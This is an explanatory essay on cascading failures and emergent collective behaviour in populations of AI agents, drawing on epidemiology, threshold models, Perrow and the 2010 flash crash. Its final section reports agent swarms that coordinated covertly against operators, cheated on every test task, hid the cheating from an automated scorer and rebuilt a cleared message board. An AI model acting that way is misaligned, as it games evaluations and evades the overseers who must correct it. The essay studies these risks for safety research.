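# Cascading failures and collective behaviour in large populations of interacting AI systems

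## How a small event can spread through a population of AI agents

A cascading failure is a series of failures in which each one makes the next more likely. The textbook example is a power grid, where one line trips, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, and some of those trip too. Researchers now ask whether something similar can happen among AI agents, which are growing in number and increasingly interact with one another instead of with people. The subject also includes collective behaviour more broadly, meaning whatever a large group of agents does that nobody would expect from watching one of them.

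An agent here is usually a large language model together with software that lets it act. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe a loop in which the system produces a plan, acts on its surroundings with its tools, reads the result, and repeats. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, note that agents already shop, search for information and post on social media for their users.

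A population is any set of agents whose actions can affect one another, whether or not anyone meant them to interact. One company may control every agent in it, or several companies may share a platform and a set of rules. On the open internet, nobody is in charge, and a company's agent will meet agents the company knows nothing about.

Agents can affect one another through messages, but also by changing a shared file or a website that another agent reads the next day. A purchasing agent can push up a price, and every other agent in that market then reacts to the new price without any contact with the buyer. A note in a shared memory or a post on a forum can steer an agent that starts work months later. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should study these interactions, where one agent's output becomes another's input. They would vary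 features such as who can address whom, which outputs are visible and after what delay, who moves first, and what each agent's memory keeps. Unlike in a human crowd, designers choose most of these features.

A feedback loop forms when an agent's output returns to it as input through other agents. Suppose two shops each run a pricing agent told to charge 2% less than the other shop. Either instruction seems harmless on its own, but together they make each price cut trigger another, and after 35 cuts the price has halved.

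### Cascade, contagion and correlated failure

A cascade can be a series of choices or a series of failures. It can spread by contagion, in which a behaviour, instruction or fault passes from one agent to another. For example, an agent may copy a malicious instruction from a web page into a message, and the recipient may carry it out. A cascade can also happen without contagion, when one agent's failure leads to a different failure in another. If one agent stalls, its work may go to a second, which becomes overloaded and skips a check, so a third acts on bad data.

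In a correlated failure, many agents fail at once because they share a cause, such as the same underlying model, and not because the failure spreads between them. Suppose a thousand agents process invoices, and each has a 1% chance of an error on any given day. If the errors are independent, about ten agents fail each day, and a day with a hundred failures is extremely unlikely. If all thousand run on one model, and whatever causes one to fail causes them all to fail, then all thousand fail on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. The average is ten failures a day in both cases. Adding more agents makes the daily failure rate steadier if the errors are independent, but if the cause is shared, all the agents still fail together just as often.

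In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove that when the agents in their model share a foundation model, worst-case losses cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents are added. They call such a population a monoculture. Both are economists at the US Federal Reserve, writing in a personal capacity. The numbers in their paper are illustrative, so the proof does not establish how large the losses would be in practice. The shared cause does not have to be a fault. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how competing firms' agents, trained on overlapping data, could settle on the same strategy without colluding. It also raises the simpler case of many critical services depending on a few cloud and model providers.

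Contagion and correlated failure look much the same from outside, because in both cases many agents misbehave at about the same time. They need different remedies, since cutting the links between agents stops contagion but doesn't fix a shared flaw. In practice the two also occur together. An attack that works on one copy of a model will probably work on other copies, so a monoculture makes contagion easier. Nagaraj and Lee describe another case, in which agents defer to their peers more when conditions worsen, and so start to move together even though no common shock has hit them.

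### The branching number

Whether a contagion dies out or spreads widely depends mainly on the branching number R, the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects. Epidemiologists call R the reproductive number, and their results apply to AI agents with little change.

If R is below 1, every chain dies out in the end. One affected agent affects R others on average, those affect R² between them, and so on, which gives a total of

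1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

If each affected agent affects R others on average, and R is below 1, an event reaches an average of 1/(1 − R) agents, counting the first. That is 2 agents at R = 0.5, 5 at R = 0.8, and 20 at R = 0.95. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) uses this formula for diseases that jump from animals to people but don't yet spread well among them. The average is rather misleading, because most chains stop almost at once while a few run long.

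When R is above 1, a cascade can keep growing until it runs short of unaffected agents, but it may still die out early by chance. In Arinaminpathy and McLean's model, the probability of this is 1/Rⁿ, where n is the number of agents affected at the start. At R = 1.5, a cascade that starts with one agent dies out two times in three, compared with about 13% of the time for one that starts with five separate agents. If a few agents do most of the spreading, more introductions die out, but those that take hold tend to grow faster at first (Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*).

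How far does a cascade get once it has taken hold? Call the final share of affected agents z, and assume a large, well-mixed population, in which any agent is equally likely to reach any other. Each affected agent reaches R others, so the average agent gets reached Rz times. When hits land at random, the chance of escaping all of them is exp(−Rz). The agents that escape are the remaining share, 1 − z, and so

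z = 1 − exp(−Rz).

We can find z by repeated substitution, since no simple formula gives it. At R = 1.5, substituting z = 0.5 into the right-hand side of the equation gives 0.53. Substituting that result gives 0.55, then 0.56, and the values settle at 0.583, so the cascade reaches about 58% of the population. At R = 2, it reaches 80%.

Small changes in R, the average number of agents that each affected agent goes on to affect, can greatly change the size of a cascade when R is close to 1. In a population of a million agents, one affected agent leads to a total of about 20 on average when R is 0.95. When R is 1.1, a cascade that takes hold reaches about 176,000. Giving each agent a slightly longer contact list could raise R by that much, and inspecting any one agent would reveal nothing new.

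These figures are reference points, not forecasts, because the equation assumes that every agent mixes with every other, that all are equally susceptible, and that none is affected twice. In practice, agents interact only with particular others, and an agent can pick up the same bad instruction again an hour after an operator has removed it.

Measurements on real language-model agents show the same lopsidedness. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) ran groups of 8 to 512 agents on coding, planning and question-answering tasks. They traced the new sub-tasks, revisions, objections and attempts to merge answers that each agent's claim set off. Across 1.5 million interactions, most of these cascades were small and a few were enormous, and the largest grew with the size of the group. These were cascades of ordinary work, not of faults. An R of about 1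 could explain the pattern, since Roberts and colleagues find a similar one at that value. Venkatesh and Cui instead propose that claims that attract attention early go on to attract more of it. The cascade sizes alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Thresholds and tipping points

Many choices depend on how many others have already made them, whereas disease models usually treat each exposure as a separate chance of infection. For example, people rarely walk out of a dull lecture because one other person has left, but they may well leave once twenty have.

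In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) used thresholds to explain how behavior spreads through a group. A threshold is the number or share of others who must act before a given individual does. He imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which sets off the person with threshold 1. Those two set off the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 riot.

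If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would be willing to be the second rioter, and the riot would end with one participant. Granovetter remarks that a reporter would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

So groups with near-identical members can produce opposite outcomes, and the outcome is poor evidence of what the members are like. A group with a low average threshold can even fail to act when one with a much higher average does. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. They are all eager to act, but none of them ever does because nobody will go first. Granovetter's first crowd had an average threshold of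 49.5, and everyone in it rioted. A cascade reaches everyone only if, at every level of participation short of the whole group, the number of people willing to act at that level exceeds the number already acting.

The gap in the second square also illustrates a tipping point, which is the smallest initial push that makes a cascade reach most of the population. Here, that push is one additional person. If a stranger arrives and breaks a window too, there are two rioters, so both people with threshold 2 join in, and the rest of the crowd follows.

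Granovetter found similar effects in less artificial crowds. He gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. As it increased, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 just past a standard deviation of 12.2. He also considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city with thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%. In 37% of these crowds, nobody was willing to start a riot. In another 14%, one person started but nobody was willing to be second. More than half of the crowds would therefore stay quiet while others would riot, even though all came from the same city with the same mix of attitudes.

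Testing individuals can still be useful. In Granovetter's model, anyone who knows every person's threshold can compute the outcome, because the share acting in the next round is the share whose thresholds the current round has met. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, states on its page about the study that examining individual agents cannot identify failures of this kind. That claim is too strong for Granovetter's model. His examples show only that the outcome can't be reliably inferred from the average threshold, or from a sample that misses the one person who matters. On a network, the calculation also requires knowing who sees whom, since a small start can grow there only if one active neighbour is often enough to move an agent.

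Another reason for caution in applying Granovetter's riot model to AI is that its people obey their thresholds exactly. When Macy and Evtushenko let them err occasionally, at an average rate of 3% in one version, most of the unpredictability went away, because somebody usually acted by accident and filled the gap in thresholds. Language-model agents behave more like these error-prone people. When Baumann and Starnini repeatedly asked one whether it would share a post, its probability of saying yes usually rose gradually with the number of contacts who had shared it. A missing person in the chain may therefore matter less among agents than in Granovetter's riot. Randomness can also start a cascade where nobody is willing to go first, since sooner or later one member acts by chance. Macy and Evtushenko found both effects stronger in larger groups.

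### Why a rational agent may ignore its own evidence

Granovetter's rioters join because a larger crowd makes it safer. People also copy others because other people's choices are evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that a whole population can make the same mistake even when everyone uses this evidence sensibly.

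*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private clue that is right with probability p, say 70%, and can see what earlier people chose but not their clues. In the paper's example, Ann goes first and follows her clue. Bob can infer Ann's clue from her choice. If his own clue agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.

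Suppose Ann and Bob both adopt, and Carol's clue is bad. She knows that Ann's was good. Bob's was probably good too, though he may have had a bad one and tossed a coin. Weighing all three clues, Carol puts the chance that adopting is right at about 57%, so she adopts despite her own clue. She would have adopted whatever her clue was, so the next person learns nothing from her choice. Dan is therefore in the same position as Carol, and so is everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which each individual does best to follow those ahead regardless of private information. Herding is a looser term for following others' choices instead of one's own judgement.

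It happens fast. With clues that are 70% accurate, a cascade has begun after two people 79% of the time. The chance that the population ends up in the correct one is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)),

which comes to about 75%. That is barely better than the 70% each person would manage alone, and it does not improve with numbers. A million people who pooled their clues would almost never be wrong; a million who see only one another's choices are wrong a quarter of the time. Order decides a great deal. Two good clues followed by two bad ones lead everyone to adopt, and the same four clues in reverse lead everyone to reject. A slightly better-informed first mover makes it worse, since Bob then defers to Ann at once and the entire population runs on her one clue.

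Such a cascade is also easy to break. It is based on little more evidence than one person has, so one new public fact of the same quality can reverse it, no matter how many people have joined.

The result depends on two assumptions that may not hold for AI agents. The first is that people see only each other's choices. Agents can also share their reasons and data, and if they do so honestly, the evidence accumulates as it should. The second is that people's clues are independent. Agents running on the same model may share a blind spot. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than it appears, and an agent that treats their judgments as independent will follow them too confidently.

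### Three views of the danger

Few people dispute these mechanisms, but they disagree about what danger the mechanisms pose among AI agents. One view is that the danger resembles accidents in tightly linked systems, where harm spreads through the links without anyone intending it. Nagaraj and Lee's account of financial risk is an example. A second view is that a group of agents can acquire aims that no designer gave it and no member would pursue alone. The most directly relevant case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by about 700 OpenAI agents. A third view is that both dangers are overstated or that ordinary engineering can contain them. Experiments can address much of this disagreement by testing whether agents follow the crowd more than people do, whether tests on one agent can predict what thousands will do, whether copies of one model fail together,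 and whether a harmful instruction passed from agent to agent keeps an R above 1 outside the laboratory. The second view also needs evidence that agents that behave well individually can form a group that does not.

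## The view that cascades are accidents of tightly linked systems

People who see cascades as accidents believe that a whole population of agents can fail although none of them has a harmful goal. In the strictest form of the view, this can happen even when every agent does its job properly, because the damage comes from how the jobs interact. The argument began with the study of industrial accidents, long before language models existed.

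### Perrow's normal accidents

On 28 March 1979, four separate failures combined at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor core melted before the operators understood what was happening. The sociologist Charles Perrow blamed the system more than its operators. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he traced such accidents to two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling.

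A system has interactive complexity when its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* describes coupling as how easily an event in one part affects remote parts. A tightly coupled process must also finish within a certain period once it has begun, according to PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a review on an American patient-safety site. Many health-care organisations are complex, but by that test only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

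Either property alone is manageable. People have time to work out what went wrong in a complex but loosely coupled system, and in a simple but tightly coupled one they have little time but can usually see what has broken. When a system has both, small failures combine in ways that nobody understands until the harm is done. Perrow called the result a normal accident, meaning that it follows from how the system is built, even if it is very rare.

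According to the theory, safeguards can contribute to accidents, because each one adds a part that can interact with the rest of the system. Princeton University Press's page for *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. The theory also implies a conflict over who should be in charge. A *Book Review* of Perrow's work explains that unpredictable interactions require operators on the spot to act promptly and independently, whereas tight coupling requires central control. Someone running a thousand AI agents would face the same choice between letting each agent improvise and making it wait for approval. Perrow thought that society should abandon some technologies, and scale back others or redesign them with simpler interactions and looser links.

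Not everyone accepts Perrow's claim that these accidents are inevitable. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous systems and have avoided catastrophe. The claim is also hard to test, because a complex system that has not yet had an accident may still have one later.

### How an overload spreads

Perrow's theory does not give the size of a cascade. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, built a simple model that does. Its nodes could be power stations or the routers that direct internet traffic. At every time step, each pair of nodes exchanges one unit of electricity or data along the shortest path between them. A node's load L is the number of these paths that run through it. Spare capacity costs money, so each node can handle only a fixed proportion more than its normal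 load:

capacity = (1 + a) × L.

The number a is the tolerance. At a = 0.2, every node has 20% to spare.

A cascade starts when one node is removed. The traffic that passed through it takes other paths, which raises the load on some of the remaining nodes. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails permanently. These failures reroute traffic again, and the process repeats until every surviving node can carry its load.

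In a small example, four servers normally carry loads of 60, 50, 40 and 20 units, and when one fails, the others share its load equally. (In the full model, the shortest paths determine how the load is redistributed.) If the busiest server fails, each of the others takes on 20 of its 60 units, and their loads rise to 70, 60 and 40.

If a is 0.9, those three servers can handle 95, 76 and 38 units. The smallest is carrying 40, so it fails, and its load raises the other two to 90 and 80. The server with a limit of 76 fails next. Its 80 units move to the last server, which then has 170 units against a limit of 95 and fails too. If a is 1.1, the limits are 105, 84 and 42, and nothing fails after the first removal. Making each server about a tenth bigger keeps three of the four running. In the cascade, no server had a defect, and each passed on its work as designed.

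In an overload, every failure leaves more work for each remaining node, so later failures happen more easily. A contagion, by contrast, tends to slow down as it runs out of unaffected agents.

Motter and Lai ran their model on networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest. Removing a node at random usually did little. When every node could carry 20% more than its normal load (a = 0.2), removing the most heavily loaded node shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load (a = 1), the same removal shrank the connected part of the network by more than 20%. No cascade occurred in a network where each node had exactly three links, even with only 5% spare capacity (a = 0.05).

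They also tested a map of the power grid of the western United States. Removing a single heavily loaded node left less than half of the grid connected, even at a = 1. Removing the nodes with the most links did not cause such a collapse, so protecting only the best-connected stations would have left the dangerous ones unprotected.

Among AI agents, the heavily loaded node might be an agent that hands out work to hundreds of others, or a company whose model they all use. However, the cascade model rests on pessimistic assumptions. Failed nodes never recover, and nobody can delay or drop traffic, although software operators can do both in practice.

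### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented cascade among automated systems happened in US financial markets on 6 May 2010. Staff of the two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it for almost five months and published their findings on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the findings at length.

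Investors were already nervous that day because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a selling program with a target of 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute. The program did not consider price or how long the sale would take.

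High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long, were among the first buyers. Other buyers were scarce, so these firms soon began selling the contracts to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* cites figures from the official report showing that they traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, about 49% of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The investigators compared this to a game of hot potato.

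The rule of selling 9% of volume can turn such trading into a feedback loop. If fast traders raise the market's volume from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute by passing contracts back and forth, the selling program doubles its own sales from 900 to 1,800 a minute, even though no new buyers have appeared.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, while the price fell by 5.1%. By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. In the last half-second, sales of just 1,100 contracts lowered the price by 12.75 points. Stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a given level, caused almost half of that drop within five milliseconds. Each such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next.

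At that moment, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the halt. The exchange then set a new price by auction and trading resumed. The price steadied and began to climb. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving buyers time to return.

The pause ended the fall in the futures, but many individual shares kept falling. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, had been buying the cheap futures and selling shares, which spread the fall from futures to shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, most prices had recovered.

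### Who or what caused the crash

The official report did not name the seller. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, which said it had not meant to disrupt the market. CME Group defended the sale as legitimate and pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume. In *The Telltale Trade*, a trade-press column, Daly pointed to the seller's unsophisticated program and the already skittish market. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

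Many people blamed the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues checked this in the final version of *The Flash Crash*, using records of every E-mini trade by every account on 6 May and the three days before. They report that the link between price changes and the fast traders' buying and selling was the same during the fall as on the earlier days. Traditional market makers, who trade more slowly and make up a smaller part of the market, did change their behaviour. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

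An earlier version of the paper, revised in 2014, places more blame on the fast traders. It concludes that although they did not cause the crash, they made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. They also did this on ordinary days. From 3 to 5 May, they made about 34% of the purchases in which the buyer accepted a seller's asking price, but about 58% of those just before the price rose. This habit only speeds up small price changes in a calm market, but it makes prices fall further when everyone is selling.

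This is strong evidence for the accident view. The fast traders' programs behaved much the same on 5 May as on the day of the crash. Their usual behaviour became dangerous only when combined with a huge sale and a shortage of buyers.

Not all the trading involved in the crash was innocent, though. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, a trick that makes supply or demand look greater than it is. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed.

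### From trading programs to AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to apply this thinking to AI. One of its case studies is the flash crash, in which the stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues expect networks of AI agents to be larger than human ones because software is easy to copy, faster because agents act quickly, and more densely connected because one agent can do many kinds of work. In Perrow's terms, the extra speed would make these networks more tightly coupled, and the extra connections would make them more complex.

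Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents want. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to cooperate, as when two self-driving cars trying to avoid a crash swerve the same way. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete, such as in a market. Making each agent loyal to its owner is therefore not enough to prevent these failures, since loyal agents will still clash if their owners' interests do.

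They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Two concern the links between agents: network effects, where a small change in the connections transforms the behaviour of the whole group, and destabilising dynamics, which arise when agents keep adapting to one another. Two more are that agents may have information others lack and may be unable to make promises others will trust. Selection pressures can favour bad traits, for instance when developers keep whichever agents beat their rivals. Multi-agent security covers attacks that use or exploit several agents at once. Emergent agency is the possibility that a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack.

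Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider a case that should be easier, where one organisation controls all the agents. They wrote the report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, with support from the Australian government. Even under common control, they warn, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

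Reid and colleagues describe six ways in which such a group can fail. In a company, for example, one agent might register new employees, a second open their computer accounts and a third set up their pay. A cascading reliability failure occurs if the first agent enters the wrong start date and the others act on it. A communication failure occurs if the date is right but the second agent misreads the message. In a monoculture collapse, all three agents stumble over the same unusual contract because they run on similar models. Conformity bias may lead an agent assigned to check the date to accept it because the others have. An agent with a deficient theory of mind misjudges what others know, as when the pay agent wrongly assumes that the accounts agent knows about a change of plan. Mixed-motive dynamics may lead each agent to meet its own department's target at the expense of the company.

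Most of the failures on the Gradient Institute's list begin with a mistake or weakness in at least one agent. Only mixed-motive dynamics clearly fits the strict claim that a system can fail while every agent works properly. The list mainly supports the milder claim that interaction can turn small errors into large ones.

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) looked for harms that could affect a large part of society, and worked out two scenarios in detail. In the first, AI agents trade power and help balance supply and demand on a smart electricity grid. The agents might all buy or sell together and make prices swing, or keep prices high without any agreement to do so. Different kinds of agents might also interact chaotically, or develop a way of communicating that nobody designed. In the second scenario, agents interacting in social welfare could end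 up scoring citizens on their behaviour even though nobody had set up a scoring system. That harm might build up slowly, without a sudden collapse. Darius and colleagues compare this to the way social media can gradually polarise a society.

### How much of this has anyone measured?

The main objection to this work is that it consists largely of lists, analogies and imagined scenarios. A smart-grid scenario can show that a failure is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Reid and colleagues leave the severity of failures out of their report because it depends so much on how an organisation uses its agents. The lists also draw on one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that the risks are real. Darius and colleagues generalise many of the risks in Hammond and colleagues' report, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) repeats that report's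 count of seven risk factors.

Much of the objection comes from the researchers' own admissions. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still rare, and that those in use were often tightly controlled, as in automated warehouses. Research on unstable dynamics had mostly used small, abstract games with simple learning programs, and the researchers knew of no case of chaotic behaviour among the most advanced AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation conceded in *New Report*, its announcement of their work, that most of the dynamics had "not yet emerged". Groups of agents have become more common since then, but that alone does not show how often they fail.

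Hammond and colleagues cite measurements from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017. Profit margins then rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations, and by 9% across all areas with any competition. They take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. In 2011, two pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. In both cases, programs produced results that their owners probably did not intend. But the programs were far simpler than today's agents, and the petrol prices did lasting harm to customers rather than setting off a cascade.

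In their own experiment, GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles, and GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles. After every rewrite, GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions from the new text. Its score fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite. An editor checking each version against the previous one might well tolerate a loss that small, but the result shows how small errors can add up along a chain. It probably overstates the problem for current systems, since GPT-3.5 is an old model and nothing in the chain checked the text against the original article.

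The researchers also reply that waiting for better evidence could mean waiting for a serious accident. Developers mostly test agents one at a time, although the agents will soon work among many others. Hammond and colleagues therefore want tests on groups of agents, simulations of large populations, and studies of how well both match real use. This work would be worth doing even if the danger turned out to be small, because it would help researchers estimate the danger.

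Good data may be hard to get. Kirilenko and colleagues could establish what the fast traders did only because they had confidential records of every trade, on calm days as well as during the crash. They also wanted to estimate the costs that fast traders impose on market makers, but the CFTC closed academic access to the data after they published their first results.

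## The view that a group of AI agents can acquire aims of its own

In the second view, the serious danger is a group of agents that works together against its operators, though no member set out to do so. Operators can end an accident by finding and removing its cause, but a group with an aim may look for a way around whatever the operators do to stop it.

Hammond and colleagues call this danger emergent agency. It drew wider attention after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and began working as a team. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worries that AI systems are already better than people at this kind of cooperation. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) described the agents as a swarm that could "alter their own goals through collective bootstrapping". A swarm is a population of agents that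 coordinate on shared work, and a rogue swarm does so without permission.

The July attack better supports the milder claim that a group can strengthen bad tendencies its members already have. It does not show that well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) points out that an agent was unlikely to find the others' messages unless it was already looking for ways to cheat on its task.

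A group may also have abilities that its members lack. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues proposed that general intelligence may appear in a network of less capable agents before any single system has it. One agent might be good at finding information, another at writing software and a third at planning. A developer could test each agent for dangerous abilities and find none, even if the network already had some.

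### When a group counts as an agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes that a group is a collective agent if people can correctly predict its behaviour by treating it as one agent that rationally pursues a goal. The predictions must also hold after someone changes the situation, for instance by altering what the members want. Many philosophers have asked for more, such as members who keep one another's thoughts in mind, but this test uses only behaviour.

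Their simplest example is a common kind of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic is trained to predict the reward for each action accurately, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Suppose a left button gives 3 points and a right button gives 5. The critic learns to predict 3 and 5, so the actor presses the right button. If someone raises the left button's reward to 8, the critic revises its prediction and the actor switches to the left button.

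The critic aims for accurate predictions and the actor only follows them, so neither aims for points. But treating the pair as one agent that wants as many points as possible correctly predicts both choices, so the pair passes the test. The pair also has an incentive to manipulate its surroundings to get more reward, although a standard analysis finds no such incentive in either the actor or the critic.

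Any behaviour is consistent with an agent that values every outcome equally, so the test needs a further requirement. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group whose members never adjust their strategies cannot be a non-trivial agent.

In one simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. When each country used median voting, the errors were 89% smaller than those of a baseline that assumed no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the errors were 9% larger than the baseline's. How much a group behaves like an agent can therefore depend on the rules that connect its members.

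The same test could apply to a swarm. If a hundred agents are each trying to pass their own exam, making one exam harder should affect only the agent taking it. If the agents share an aim, others should change what they are doing in order to help. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR who helped investigate the July attack, uses a similar standard in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* (2026). Cotra notes that people talk about what Microsoft wants because it helps them predict what the company will do. In July, some agents risked their own results to gather information for the others, which fits a shared aim. But several of those agents expected to fail anyway, and at least one other agent backed out to protect its score.

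### Why a rogue swarm might become more ambitious

Anderson argues that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. The argument has three steps, which Anderson calls formation, drift and selection. Its core loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on indirect takeover risk from agent swarms. Anderson concedes that the July attack gives "mixed evidence" for the conclusion, but expects the underlying pressures to grow as agents become more capable.

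Group formation favours ambitious goals because an agent with such a goal is less likely to succeed alone and so has more reason to recruit others. Suppose 900 agents have modest goals and 100 have ambitious ones. If 2% of the modest agents (18) and half of the ambitious ones (50) get stuck and look for help, almost three-quarters of the recruiters will be ambitious, though only a tenth of the population is.

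Anderson's argument works only if modest tasks are usually easy. On the hacking test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, an estimated 30–40% of the problems were impossible, according to Cotra. If 30% of the modest agents in the example got stuck, 270 of them would look for help, and the ambitious agents would make up only 16% of the recruiters. The agents in July mostly sought one another out after getting stuck, as the argument predicts, but most of them had got stuck on an impossible task.

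OpenAI believes that its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work as subagents, which take orders from a lead agent. Anderson would find that less worrying than if the agents had learned that teaming up is a good way to succeed at almost anything. But copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate test runs, through public code repositories, when the UK AI Security Institute tested the model. Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers. For now, that may limit how well a swarm can stay coordinated.

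Anderson admits that drift is a more speculative step. If agents in a swarm occasionally pick up new goals, those with ambitious goals have more reason to win others over, so ambitious goals should spread more. But agents that make more attempts may also persuade a smaller share of those they approach. Suppose an agent with an ambitious goal approaches ten others and persuades 5% of them, while an agent with a modest goal approaches four and persuades 30%. The branching number R is 0.5 for the ambitious goal, which will die out, and 1.2 for the modest one, which can spread. Anderson says it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more readily after accounting for the number of attempts.

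Anderson also notes that the July swarm stuck to the unambitious goal of getting the answers to its tests. In Cotra's account, the goal stayed the same, but the agents' methods became far more ambitious. Within about four hours, they had found a way to cheat on every task, and they then spent five days on large projects to hide the cheating from an automated scorer.

Agents' loyalties might change too. *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, a post on an online forum, suggests that agents that called themselves a swarm may have begun to act like members of one, copying one another and putting the group first. Their messages would then have encouraged other agents to see themselves the same way. A commenter offers a simpler explanation, that the agents helped one another in the hope of getting help back. Researchers could check the transcripts to see whether the agents' language became more collective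 over time, and whether those that used such language also gave up more for the group.

Long-term memory could make such changes last. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes how an AI that behaves well at first could come to scheme consistently because of what it adds to its memory.

Selection acts on whole swarms because, when operators or chance events wipe out some of them, those with persistent goals are more likely to survive or come back. OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it. According to an essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, three such groups arose at OpenAI in three months, each after the previous one had gone.

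That alone does not show selection, because the same impossible tasks and shared software could have produced a new group each time. Selection requires something to pass from one group to the next. There is some evidence of this. According to Cotra, OpenAI reported that agents active on 19 July found an earlier message board and built on the work there. Accounts of the incident will probably also enter the training data of future models, although Anderson doesn't expect a large effect.

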